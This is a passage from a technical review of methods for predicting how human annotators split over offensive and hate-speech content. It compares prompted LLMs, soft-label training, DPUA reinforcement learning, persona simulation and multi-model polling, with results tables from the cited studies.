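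The same five posts could also have opposite effects on different models. Without reasoning, they reduced Qwen2.5 14B's distance on random hate speech posts from 0.206 to 0.142 and raised its F1 from 0.294 to 0.553. For the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, they increased the distance from 0.290 to 0.365 and cut the variance correlation from 0.283 to 0.111. A team that plans to use examples would need to test them on its own model and task, using some posts that have several votes each.

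Lu and colleagues tested a different kind of example with GPT-4o. Each prompt contained pairs of tweets, one offensive and one not, chosen by how much the raters had agreed on them. They tried seven mixtures on about 3,000 tweets. The next table shows four of the mixtures.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy, all tweets | Squared error, all tweets | Squared error, unanimous | Squared error, three-to-two |
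|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 0.113 | 0.056 | 0.192 |
| Unanimous | 80.9% | 0.126 | 0.065 | 0.211 |
| Three-to-two | 81.2% | 0.114 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Unanimous and three-to-two | 83.9% | 0.106 | 0.042 | 0.202 |
| All three levels of agreement | 83.5% | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.204 |

All seven mixtures of examples raised accuracy, but they also raised the squared error on three-to-two tweets. Lu and colleagues interpret this as growing overconfidence, and the arithmetic supports that interpretation. With unanimous and three-to-two examples, accuracy on three-to-two tweets rose from 60.9% to 63.6%. For a model that gives the same answer at every temperature, that improvement would have reduced the squared error by about 0.005. GPT-4o's error instead rose by 0.010, so its answers must have varied less between temperatures. This happened even though some of the examples came from close votes.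 Lu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen2.5 72B.

The overall squared error fell with three of the seven mixtures, because better predictions on clear tweets outweighed worse ones on contested tweets. A team that looked only at accuracy or average error would conclude that the examples had helped, and would miss the worse predictions on contested tweets.

### More computation and newer reasoning models

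SimBench gives little reason to expect that extra reasoning will close the gap. When Hu and colleagues varied how much four models reasoned, the scores barely changed.

| Model | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | low to high reasoning effort | 27.8 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | step-by-step prompt | 34.6 | 33.1 |
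| DeepSeek-V3 | step-by-step prompt | 32.9 | 33.2 |

Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too deliberate to reproduce answers that people often give by instinct. Their scores average over questions on which people agree and questions that divide them, so gains on one kind could hide losses on the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.5, slightly above DeepSeek-V3, so RLVR again seems not to have harmed the largest model. In Ni and colleagues' hate speech experiment, step-by-step prompting did help DeepSeek-V3, reducing the distance on random posts from 0.254 to 0.186. The benefit may therefore depend on the task, or on explicitly telling the model to consider disagreement.

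Results for newer models are mixed, and none of these tests used harmful content. *OmniSimulator* (2026), a study of models that imitate individual users' behavior, compared several Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off and reports little or no consistent gain from reasoning. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), turning reasoning on made two models' research ideas less varied and moved them further from the human distribution. Generating ideas is a very different task from predicting votes, so this result is weak evidence about labelling.

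In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model Qwen3-32B predict the soft label ten times for each item in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements datasets. A second model graded every step of the reasoning, and the researchers kept the prediction with the best grades, a method that works well in mathematics. For sarcasm, the selected predictions had an average Wasserstein distance of 1.01 from the votes, no better than the 1.00 of a single attempt. Choosing the closest of the ten each time would have given 0.51, so good predictions were often available but the grades did not identify them.

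The closest follow-up on newer reasoning models, *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found more favorable results. It tested seven open models, including Qwen3, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss-20b, on three sets of language inference questions with 100 votes per question. It compared each model's answer probabilities with the votes before and after the model wrote out its reasoning. The probabilities were closer to the votes after reasoning in 19 of 21 comparisons, mostly by small amounts. On one of the three sets, they were closer for six of the seven models even though accuracy fell for five.

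Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On the same set of questions, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy but only 8.7% of the variation in divergence. The choice of model reading the text accounted for 83.3% of the variation in divergence on that set, and 68% and 77% on the other two. Most of the text's effect on accuracy came from near its end, where the conclusion usually appears. The text determined which answer was most probable, while the probabilities of the other answers depended mostly on the model.

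This experiment compares reasoning models with themselves, so it cannot show whether ordinary models built on the same bases would have matched the votes better. Developers also did not train the reasoning models to answer without reasoning, which may have made the "before" scores unusually poor.

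## Training models on vote shares

Researchers can train a model on how real raters divided over thousands of posts, instead of describing a group of raters in a prompt. This requires a dataset that keeps the individual votes. Researchers use some of the posts for training and the rest for testing.

### How a soft-label loss works

During training, a *loss* measures how far the model's output is from a target, and the software adjusts the model to reduce it. For the car-park post, which three of five raters called offensive, the majority label sets a target of 100% "offensive" and the soft label sets a target of 60%. The usual loss in both cases is cross-entropy. If q is the model's probability of "offensive", then

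majority-label loss = −ln q

soft-label loss = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The model computes q from a raw score. The *gradient* is the slope of the loss with respect to that score, which here equals q minus the target. Training raises the score when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive.

| Model's probability of "offensive" | Majority-label loss | Majority-label gradient | Soft-label loss | Soft-label gradient |
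|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.69 | −0.10 |
| 60% | 0.51 | −0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.98 | +0.30 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.85 | +0.39 |

Training on the soft label moves the model's prediction towards 60%, whether it starts above or below, while training on the majority label keeps moving it towards 100%.

Other ways of using the votes have the same effect. Treating each of the five votes as a separate training example gives an average gradient of (3(q − 1) + 2q)/5, which is again q − 0.6. Muhumuza and colleagues minimize the KL divergence from the vote shares, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) adds a soft-label term to a loss on individual votes. For a classifier that reads only the text, the same prediction minimizes both terms.

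Majority labels still carry some information about disagreement, because a model can't tell every post apart. If 60% of a population would object to each of 100 similar posts, majorities on panels of five will label about 68 of them offensive, so the best prediction for a model trained on those labels is 68%. If 80% would object, the best prediction is 94%. Training on majority labels therefore makes the model exaggerate agreement, even more so if it memorizes the label of each training post.

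### Small classifiers trained on the votes

Ni and colleagues compared their prompted models with two small classifiers, DeBERTa-V3 and ModernBERT. Both are *encoders*, models that read a text and output a score instead of writing a reply. For the hate speech task, they trained both classifiers on 2,000 Gab posts with at least four raters each, for a total of at least 8,000 votes. The loss was the squared difference between the predicted and recorded vote shares.

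The last column of the table gives the best result on each measure from 30 combinations of model size, reasoning and examples, all using stated percentages. Choosing the best result after the fact overstates how well the prompted models perform.

| Measure on Gab posts | DeBERTa | ModernBERT | Best prompted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance correlation, random posts | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.461 |
| Distance, random posts | 0.115 | 0.141 | 0.135 |
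| F1 on the majority label, random posts | 0.495 | 0.368 | 0.553 |
| Distance, contested posts | 0.256 | 0.246 | 0.180 |

On random posts, DeBERTa beat every prompted model, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters, at predicting both the vote shares and which posts would divide people. ModernBERT was trained on the same data but did not beat the best prompted models, so training on vote shares does not guarantee better predictions than prompting.

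On contested posts, DeBERTa did worse than 24 of the 30 prompted settings, though it beat every distribution obtained by sampling. A likely reason is *regression toward the average*. When a model can't tell a group of posts apart, its squared error is lowest if it predicts the group's average vote share for all of them. If three quarters of a group of angry political posts have a hate share of 10% and the rest have a share of 50%, the best single prediction is 20%, which is 10 points too high for the clear posts and 30 points too low for the divided ones. Most Gab posts get few hate votes, so this would make predictions for contested posts too low.

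The same tendency could explain why ModernBERT did so well on contested items in the chatbot helpfulness task even though it couldn't identify them. Raters there chose between two replies, so the average vote share was probably close to half, and a prediction near the average is also near any contested vote. ModernBERT's distance was much larger on random items, at 0.269, the reverse of the pattern on Gab. ModernBERT also beat the best prompt on contested items in the three emotion tasks, by 0.006 to 0.030.

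Part of DeBERTa's error on contested posts may be sampling noise, because some of these posts got a close vote only by chance. If 25% of a population considers a post hateful, a panel of four will split evenly 21% of the time. A perfect predictor would answer 25% and appear to be 25 points too low. Collecting new votes on the contested posts would show how much of the error remains.

### Fine-tuning a language model on tweets with split votes

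Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on tweets from MD-Agreement, the dataset with five votes per tweet. They drew 1,800 tweets from each level of agreement and trained the model on single levels and on mixtures of levels. The model learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so its training data contained no vote shares. They estimated its predicted share by averaging its answers at five temperatures, as in their test of models that had not been fine-tuned.

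| Tweets used for training | Accuracy, all tweets | Squared error, all tweets | Squared error, unanimous | Squared error, three-to-two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 0.186 | 0.135 | 0.229 |
| Unanimous | 75.8% | 0.167 | 0.106 | 0.237 |
| Three-to-two | 74.0% | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Four-to-one and three-to-two | 82.5% | 0.108 | 0.040 | 0.198 |
| All three levels | 84.2% | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.215 |

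With all three levels, the overall error fell from 0.186 to 0.111, but almost all of the improvement came from tweets on which most raters agreed. On tweets that split raters three to two, the error fell only from 0.229 to 0.215. The overall error was also only slightly lower than the 0.115 that would result from answering 36%, the average share in the test set, for every tweet.

Training only on three-to-two tweets reduced the error on such tweets the most, to 0.167. The majority label of a close vote is hard to predict from the text, so a model trained on such labels is less likely to become certain, and its answers probably varied more between temperatures. Lu and colleagues warn that training on close votes alone may make a model worse at handling clear cases. But accuracy on unanimous tweets rose slightly, from 85.2% to 86.5%, which is a smaller gain rather than a loss.

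The researchers recommend mixing levels of agreement. Models trained on the mixtures were much more accurate, but if the team combined the sets of 1,800 tweets, the mixtures also contained two or three times as many tweets. A fair test of mixing would keep the total number of tweets the same.

### Rewarding a model for matching the votes

Some of the same researchers later developed a method that uses the vote shares in training. Lu, Ji and colleagues call it Disagreement Perception and Uncertainty Alignment (DPUA). The model gives a label, a short explanation and a confidence between 50% and 100%. An answer of "offensive" with 75% confidence counts as a predicted 75/25 split between "offensive" and "not offensive" votes, and "not offensive" with 75% confidence counts as 25/75.

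The datasets had no written explanations, so GPT-4o wrote them using the majority label and the votes. Each explanation justifies the label and then gives reasons some readers might disagree. The team checked 500 explanations and judged most of them to be sound.

The first phase is supervised fine-tuning, with a separate loss for each part of the answer. The weights on these losses depend on the raters' agreement C, the share who chose the majority label:

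weight on the label = C − 0.4

weight on the explanation = 0.1 × (1.1 − C)

weight on the confidence = 1.

Clear tweets therefore count more when the model learns to label, and divided tweets count more when it learns to explain. This phase trains the model to reproduce a number as text, so if the target is "0.6", the loss is not automatically smaller for "0.7" than for "0.9".

The second phase uses reinforcement learning to correct this. For each tweet, the model writes several answers, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. One part of the reward is 1 minus the distance between the predicted and recorded vote shares. Unlike the reward used to train most reasoning models, this gives partial credit to answers that are close.

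The other part of the reward is for the explanation. GPT-4o-mini compares it with the reference and gives one score for justifying the label and another for identifying reasons to disagree. The relative weight of these two scores also depends on the vote.

| Raters' votes | Weight on the label in phase one | Weight on the explanation in phase one | Reward for explanation: justifying the label / reasons to disagree |
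|---|---|---|---|
| Five to zero | 0.6 | 0.01 | 86% / 14% |
| Four to one | 0.4 | 0.03 | 57% / 43% |
| Three to two | 0.2 | 0.05 | 29% / 71% |

One test tweet asked, "Why does the mayor look like a Soy version of Justin Trudeau." Three of five raters called it offensive. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen-3 answered "not offensive" with 95% confidence, which amounts to predicting that 5% of raters would call the tweet offensive. That answer would earn 0.45 for matching the votes. After training, the model answered "offensive" with 75% confidence, which would earn 0.85. Its explanation was that "soy" is an insult to a man's masculinity, but that some readers might take the tweet as dark humor. An answer of "not offensive" with 55% confidence would also earn 0.85, so the reward for matching the votes does little to favor the majority label when the vote is close.

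Because the reward uses plain distance, it can also slightly favor overconfident answers when panels are small.

### How much DPUA improved the match

Lu, Ji and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 6,592 MD-Agreement tweets and tested them on another 3,057. The errors in the table are average distances between vote shares.

| Training | Qwen-3 accuracy | Qwen-3 error | Llama 3.1 error |
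|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.269 | 0.316 |
| Majority labels | 81.7% | 0.196 | 0.240 |
| Label, explanation and confidence | 80.4% | 0.173 | 0.193 |
| The same, then a reward for correct labels | 81.9% | 0.168 | 0.182 |
| Full DPUA | 83.6% | 0.160 | 0.169 |

About two thirds of Qwen-3's improvement came from ordinary training on majority labels, which taught it what these raters usually consider harmful. Adding the explanation and confidence to the training targets accounted for about a fifth, and the reweighting and vote-share reward accounted for the remaining eighth. For Llama, majority labels accounted for about half of the improvement. The comparison may understate the benefit of majority labels, because the models trained on them had to state a confidence in the test without having been trained to do so.

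A comparison with constant confidence helps to show whether DPUA's confidence carries information about disagreement. In the 2025 experiment, Llama trained on all three levels had about the same accuracy as DPUA on the same test tweets. If that model's confidence had been 80% on every tweet, its error would have been about 0.196, the same as Qwen-3's after majority-label training. DPUA's error was clearly lower, at 0.160, so its confidence must have varied usefully from tweet to tweet.

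The full method may also be fairly close to the best accuracy that five votes per tweet allow. If the true shares follow a smooth distribution that reproduces the test set's vote counts, and each rater's vote is an independent random draw, even a perfect predictor would have an average error of about 0.13. This suggests that much of the method's average error of 0.160 is noise in the votes. The average does not show whether DPUA is equally accurate on contested tweets, because more than two thirds of the test tweets were unanimous or split four to one.

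Reinforcement learning apparently helped only after the model had learned, in the first phase, to state a confidence that reflected the votes. The full method's correlation with the raters' vote shares was 0.749, and removing the reinforcement learning reduced it to about 0.71. Replacing the first phase with majority-label training, while keeping the reinforcement learning, reduced it to about 0.63, the same as majority-label training alone.

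### Training on a different task

Lu, Ji and colleagues tested whether a team without repeated votes on harmful posts could train on another subjective task instead. They trained Qwen-3 on emotional comments or sarcastic replies, then tested it on the offensive tweets.

| Training task | Majority labels | Label, explanation and confidence | Full DPUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative emotion | 0.290 | 0.249 | 0.244 |
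| Sarcasm | 0.258 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.160 |

The untrained model's error was 0.269. DPUA training on emotion reduced this error less than a quarter as much as training on offensive tweets did, and training on sarcasm reduced it a little under two fifths as much. For sarcasm, the reweighting and rewards made no difference to the error. Training on these other tasks probably taught the model to state less extreme confidence in general, and something about how readers respond to ambiguous remarks. A model still needs votes on offensive posts to learn what readers consider offensive.

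Training on majority labels for emotion produced worse predictions than no training. A constant answer of 20% offensive would also produce an error of 0.290 on these tweets.

### Preference optimization on HateWiC

DPUA rewards an answer for being close to the votes. Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues (2025) used a less detailed training signal in *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification*. The HateWiC dataset contains about 4,000 example sentences from Wiktionary, each with a term that three people judged as hateful or not in that context. The model had to predict whether all, most, half, few or none of them found the term hateful, although "half" was never correct because there were three raters.

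The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In each pair, the better answer contained the correct word and the worse one contained a fixed wrong alternative. One model had previously been through only supervised fine-tuning, and the other had also been through RLHF.

Training raised the RLHF model's macro-F1 only from 0.308 to 0.311 and lowered the supervised model's from 0.271 to 0.240. In a test on a tenth of the data with a simpler prompt, training lowered the RLHF model's score from 0.255 to 0.248.

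Macro-F1 treats "most" and "none" as equally wrong when the correct answer is "all". Converting "all", "most", "few" and "none" into vote shares of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 accounts for how far off each answer is, but the conclusion is the same. The RLHF model's average error was 0.288 before the training and 0.290 after it. The supervised model's error rose from 0.314 to 0.352, which is about the error from always answering "few".

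The trained RLHF model almost never answered "all", choosing it for only 38 of the 971 terms that every rater had found hateful. It usually chose "most" or "few" instead. Comparing the correct word with one wrong word gives the model little information about how far off its other answers are. The team also compressed the models to save memory and did little tuning of the training settings, so this version's failure does not show that preference optimization cannot work.

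### Predicting disagreement on graded scales

DPUA and HateWiC both simplify harm to a yes-or-no judgment. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) used three datasets in which people rated offensive language, hate speech or toxicity on three- or five-point scales. They fed a numerical summary of each text into small networks and compared several training targets. Some networks predicted the variance of the ratings directly, while others predicted the share of raters who chose each grade, from which the researchers calculated the variance.

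The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was roughly 0.3 to 0.45, so the networks ranked posts by disagreement better than chance, but not reliably.

| Training target | Offensive language | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels only | 0.344 | 0.435 | 0.290 |
| Variance of the ratings | 0.389 | 0.424 | 0.308 |
| All grades, ignoring their order (KL divergence) | 0.372 | 0.445 | 0.298 |
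| All grades, using their order (Wasserstein distance) | 0.393 | 0.454 | 0.307 |

The choice of loss made little difference. A loss that used the order of the grades raised the correlation by only about 0.01 to 0.02 over the KL loss, and the network trained on two labels had only slightly lower correlations. All the correlations were highest for hate speech, where each post had about 11 ratings instead of four or five, perhaps partly because more ratings give a less noisy variance to predict.

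The networks also predicted values that were too close to the middle. Their variances were too high on posts with full agreement and too low on the most divided ones. The researchers found the same problem with an *opposition index*, which measures how far raters split between the two ends of a scale:

opposition = 2 × min(share at the low end, share at the high end) × (1 − share in the middle).

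If three raters choose the lowest grade and two choose the highest, the index is 2 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.8. It reaches 1 when the raters split evenly between the lowest and highest grades. For posts with an index near 1, the predictions averaged only about 0.4.

Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that the causes include regression toward the average, the small number of strongly divided posts, and differences between raters that cannot be inferred from the text. With only four or five ratings each, some posts also reach the top of the index by chance, so even accurate predictions for them should be lower on average than their index scores. A platform could still use such predictions to decide which posts need more raters, but it should not treat a middling prediction as evidence that opinion is only mildly divided.

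### What soft labels cost on clear posts

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) measured the effect of soft labels separately for comments that annotators agreed on and comments that they disagreed on. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment in that dialect was sexist, and they were unanimous on 66% of comments across the three dialects.

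The researchers trained two Arabic encoders, MARBERT and AraBERT, with majority labels and with soft labels. They tested each on the three dialects separately and on all three together, giving eight comparisons. Soft labels moved the predictions closer to the votes on contested comments in seven of the eight. In six, they also moved the predictions further from the votes on unanimous comments.

This is what would happen if training just made all the predictions less extreme. The gain on contested comments was usually larger than the loss on unanimous ones, so the overall match improved a little. On the combined test set, the average gap between predicted and actual vote shares fell from 0.248 to 0.231. The study reports twice these values because it adds the gaps for both labels. Macro-F1 on the majority label hardly changed, at 0.765 with majority labels and 0.774 with soft labels. Some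 of the reduction in the gap may come from how the researchers selected the final models, because they chose soft-label models by their distance from the votes and majority-label models by their F1.

The encoders learned much less about which comments divide people. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured this with *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen contested comment gets a more divided prediction than a randomly chosen unanimous one. Random guessing scores 0.5. As a baseline, they trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and majority labels.

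| Model | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency baseline | 0.586 | 0.592 | 0.596 | 0.600 |
| MARBERT, majority labels | 0.642 | 0.610 | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| MARBERT, soft labels | 0.642 | 0.615 | 0.608 | 0.641 |
| AraBERT, majority labels | 0.652 | 0.580 | 0.644 | 0.615 |
| AraBERT, soft labels | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.650 | 0.647 |

Soft labels improved the ranking in seven of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.04. The encoders trained on soft labels beat the word-frequency baseline by between 0.01 and 0.08. When the researchers converted the predictions into vote counts, AraBERT trained on soft labels marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested, although the raters had split on only 25%.

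Noise in the votes explains part of the low scores. With three raters, a comment that divides a population evenly gets a unanimous vote a quarter of the time. If the raters behaved like random draws from the population, even a perfect predictor would score about 0.84 on this dataset. That estimate is rough, because the same three people judged every comment in a dialect and a model could learn their habits. But the best soft-label score, 0.664, is so far below 0.84 that noise is unlikely to be the main cause.

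A larger model that was not trained on the votes came closer to the vote shares on average but ranked the comments no better. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave GPT-5.6 Terra the raters' definition of sexism and some labelled examples, then asked how many of the three raters had called each comment sexist. On the combined test set, its estimates differed from the vote shares by 0.199 on average, a smaller gap than either soft-label encoder's. Its AUROC was 0.601, nearly identical to the word-frequency baseline's.

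## Building a crowd from simulated raters or several models

A researcher can predict how each rater would vote and then count the votes, instead of predicting the split directly. The simulated votes can come from one model playing different people, a model that has learned how real raters tend to vote, or several different models. The count will match the crowd's only if the simulated raters disagree about the same posts as people do.

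### How pooling produces a split

Suppose simulated rater j calls a post offensive with probability pⱼ and stands for a fraction wⱼ of the crowd, with the fractions adding up to 1. The pooled share is the weighted average

P = Σ wⱼpⱼ.

The pool's spread is the sum of two parts:

P(1 − P) = Σ wⱼpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + Σ wⱼ(pⱼ − P)².

The first part is the raters' own uncertainty, and the second is how much the raters differ from each other. The table shows four pools of five equally weighted raters judging the car-park post, which 60% of real raters called offensive.

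| Simulated raters' probabilities of "offensive" | Pooled share | Spread from uncertainty | Spread from differences | Total spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 58% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

Every rater in the first pool gives the same one-sided answer, so the pool gives 95% however many raters it has and however they are weighted. The last pool has the right share, but each of its members already did, so pooling did not improve the result.

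Averaging the raters' probabilities is safer than counting their votes, because recording only each rater's more likely label would turn the last pool's 60/40 split into a five-to-zero vote.

### Personas

The easiest way to simulate different raters is to describe them in the prompt. *From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026) tested this on comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. Three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were told to adopt an identity, such as a man or a woman. The study measured how often paired personas agreed and compared this with the agreement between the majority ratings of the corresponding real groups. In a second version, each persona predicted how the other group would react. The table uses the usual agreement scale, where 0 means agreement at chance level.

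| Pair | Real groups | Nemo personas | Llama 3.1 personas | Qwen 3 personas | Llama 3.1, predicting the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

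Nemo's personas disagreed about as often as the real groups did, except on ideology, but they disagreed about the wrong comments. When Piot and Parapar compared each Nemo persona's labels with the majority label of the opposite real group, agreement was between −0.10 and −0.02, no better than chance. A pool of these personas could therefore have a realistic amount of disagreement without showing which comments divide people. These results count against Piot and Parapar's suggestion that Nemo may be the best choice for preserving differences between groups.

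Llama 3.1 did much better on that test when it predicted the other group's reaction, scoring between 0.39 and 0.51. But for three of the five pairs, those predictions agreed with each other more than the real groups did, so pooling them would tend to understate the disagreement. The study did not compare pooled personas with vote shares. It also left out every "unsure" vote, and many of the group majorities must come from only one or two people.

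Personas can also be too similar. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 13B adopt personas based on the original raters, such as "Male Muslim Migrant", and label the HS-Brexit tweets and the ConvAbuse conversations. Then they trained a text classifier on the personas' labels and tested how well it predicted them.

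| Raters | HS-Brexit: agreement | HS-Brexit: classifier's F1 | ConvAbuse: agreement | ConvAbuse: classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 68.6 | 0.65 | 85.9 |
| Personas, temperature 0 | 0.81 | 72.2 | 0.91 | 83.1 |
| Personas, temperature 0.2 | 0.67 | 67.2 | 0.81 | 81.5 |
| Personas, temperature 0.5 | 0.62 | 62.2 | 0.68 | 69.4 |
| Personas, temperature 0.8 | 0.58 | 56.6 | 0.60 | 64.6 |

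On HS-Brexit, the personas at every temperature agreed with each other far more than the people did. On ConvAbuse, a temperature of 0.8 brought their agreement down to roughly the human level. But the classifier then predicted the personas' labels much less well than the people's, which suggests that the higher temperature mostly added noise.

The personas also lacked individual labelling habits. Giving the HS-Brexit classifier the identity of the person behind each label raised its F1 from 68.6 to 77.6. Giving it the identity of the persona lowered its F1 from 72.2 to 69.3 at a temperature of 0. The test is weakened by its use of Llama 2, an old model, and by an HS-Brexit prompt that asked about hate towards Brexit, not hate speech in general. Five of the eight ConvAbuse personas were also white women from the UK who differed only in name, so some of their agreement is unsurprising.

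More elaborate prompts have not solved the problem. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) includes a test on the hateful and offensive posts in HateXplain, with a prompt instructing the model to imagine having "lived your whole life shaped by this trait" and to reason in character. The personas still agreed closely with each other and did not match the real groups they represented. The three models also flagged too much content as harmful, with or without personas. More disagreement between personas is not necessarily an improvement, however. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan (2025) found substantial disagreement between personas in hate speech detection, but also labels that contradicted the reference answers.

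Describing people more precisely may even make the predictions worse. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked a model what share of various groups would call the DICES-350 conversations unsafe. Its error rose steadily as the groups became more specific, such as from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. GPT-4 had also failed to predict differences between groups on these conversations. Even a perfect simulation of groups would miss much of the disagreement, because people within a group disagree too. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) concludes that persona prompts have diminishing returns, since models already agree with different demographic groups to a similar degree.

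### Learning how real raters vote

A rater's past labels are more informative than a description of the rater. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict individual people's ratings in five datasets. Two concerned harm: 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, and DICES-350. The others covered intimacy, politeness and sentiment. With each text, the model received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number, or both.

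The ID numbers improved the predictions much more than the background details did, because they let the model learn each person's habits from that person's other ratings. The background details helped mainly when a rater's combination of details was unique and so worked like an ID. Neither made much difference for people who were not in the training data. A team therefore can't expect to train on one group of raters and simulate new people from their descriptions.

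Orlikowski and colleagues also compared the predicted and actual distributions of ratings for each text. Giving the model rater ID numbers brought the two closer together on texts that divided people, which is the aim of pooling, but made little difference on texts with more agreement. For offensiveness, the predictions were still clearly worse on divisive comments than on the rest. The baseline was also easy to beat, because without IDs or background details the model received the same input for every rater and so predicted the same rating for all of them. A model trained directly on vote shares would have been a stronger baseline.

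A model can also learn a rater's habits from examples in the prompt. Two entries in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition did this for irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference rather than harmful content. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and two other models ten of a rater's past labels, asked for that rater's next label, and counted the predicted votes. The winning system, by Sorensen and Choi, included about 16 past labels per rater for irony and 29 for sarcasm, and averaged the predicted probabilities. For sarcasm, it combined this average with the single most suitable answer for each rater. The table gives the errors of both systems, and of the winning system with parts removed.

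| System | Irony: total variation distance | Sarcasm: Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same frequent distribution for every item | 0.26 | 1.17 |
| DeMeVa with GPT-4o, best setting | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Winning system | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Without demographic details | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| With only one past label | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Without training on the competition dataset | 0.24 | 0.96 |

Removing the demographic details made almost no difference. Cutting the past labels to one clearly hurt accuracy on sarcasm, but leaving out training on the dataset hurt accuracy more on both tasks. Much of the system's accuracy therefore came from learning how people in general had voted on similar items, which a model trained on vote shares would also learn.

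Ignatev and colleagues noticed that their models often predicted unanimous votes on items that looked simple but had divided people. In one item, a commenter recalls old Indian coins and someone replies, "How old are you?" More than half the raters found the reply ironic. Ten of a rater's past labels may show that the person is generally quick to see irony, but not how they will take a particular joke. Recording only the most likely label for each rater would also have made the predicted votes more one-sided.

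In *Learning Subjective Label Distributions via Sociocultural Descriptors*, Parappan and Henao (2025) worked only with harmful content. They had DeepSeek-R1 list values that might lead people to call a text safe and values that might lead them to call it unsafe. A small network combined a numerical summary of those values with each rater's background to predict the probability that the rater would object. Averaging these probabilities gives the pooled share. The table compares how well the pooled shares from this method and from simpler ones correlated with the real shares.

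| Method | DICES-990 | DICES-350 | Cross-cultural comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Separate prediction for each rater | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Separate predictions plus background | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Full method | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The full method was best on all three datasets, but its advantage may not come from modelling raters. Separate predictions and background details together added 0.03 to 0.09. The full method added another 0.04 to 0.11, but it also changed how the network represented the text. On DICES-350, the same people rated every conversation, so their pooled share depends only on the text, and a good enough text-only model could predict it. GPT-4's ratings had reached 0.59 on DICES-350 without any training on the votes.

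A correlation also can't show whether the pooled shares are too extreme. Parappan and Henao report nearly perfect calibration, but their test can't show this either. It checks, for example, whether the real share falls within the middle 90% of the raters' predicted probabilities for 90% of the items. If the raters differed, a model that got every probability exactly right would fail this test, because the real share would be close to the average probability and would fall within that range for almost all items instead of 90%.

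### Polling different models

Using different models may produce more varied labels than giving one model different personas. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), four models labelled 825 utterances, both without a persona and with personas based on two experts' doctoral theses. Labels from one model under different personas were more alike than labels from different models under the same persona. The utterances were not harmful content, but the result fits the high agreement between Llama 2's personas.

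Disagreement between models can also help identify texts that divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* measured this disagreement as 2p(1−p), where p is the share of its 13 models that chose a label, which is twice the measure of spread used for raters. In the seven political-science tasks that people had coded more reliably, average disagreement between the models was 0.075 on texts where three people agreed and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the seven tasks coded less reliably, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

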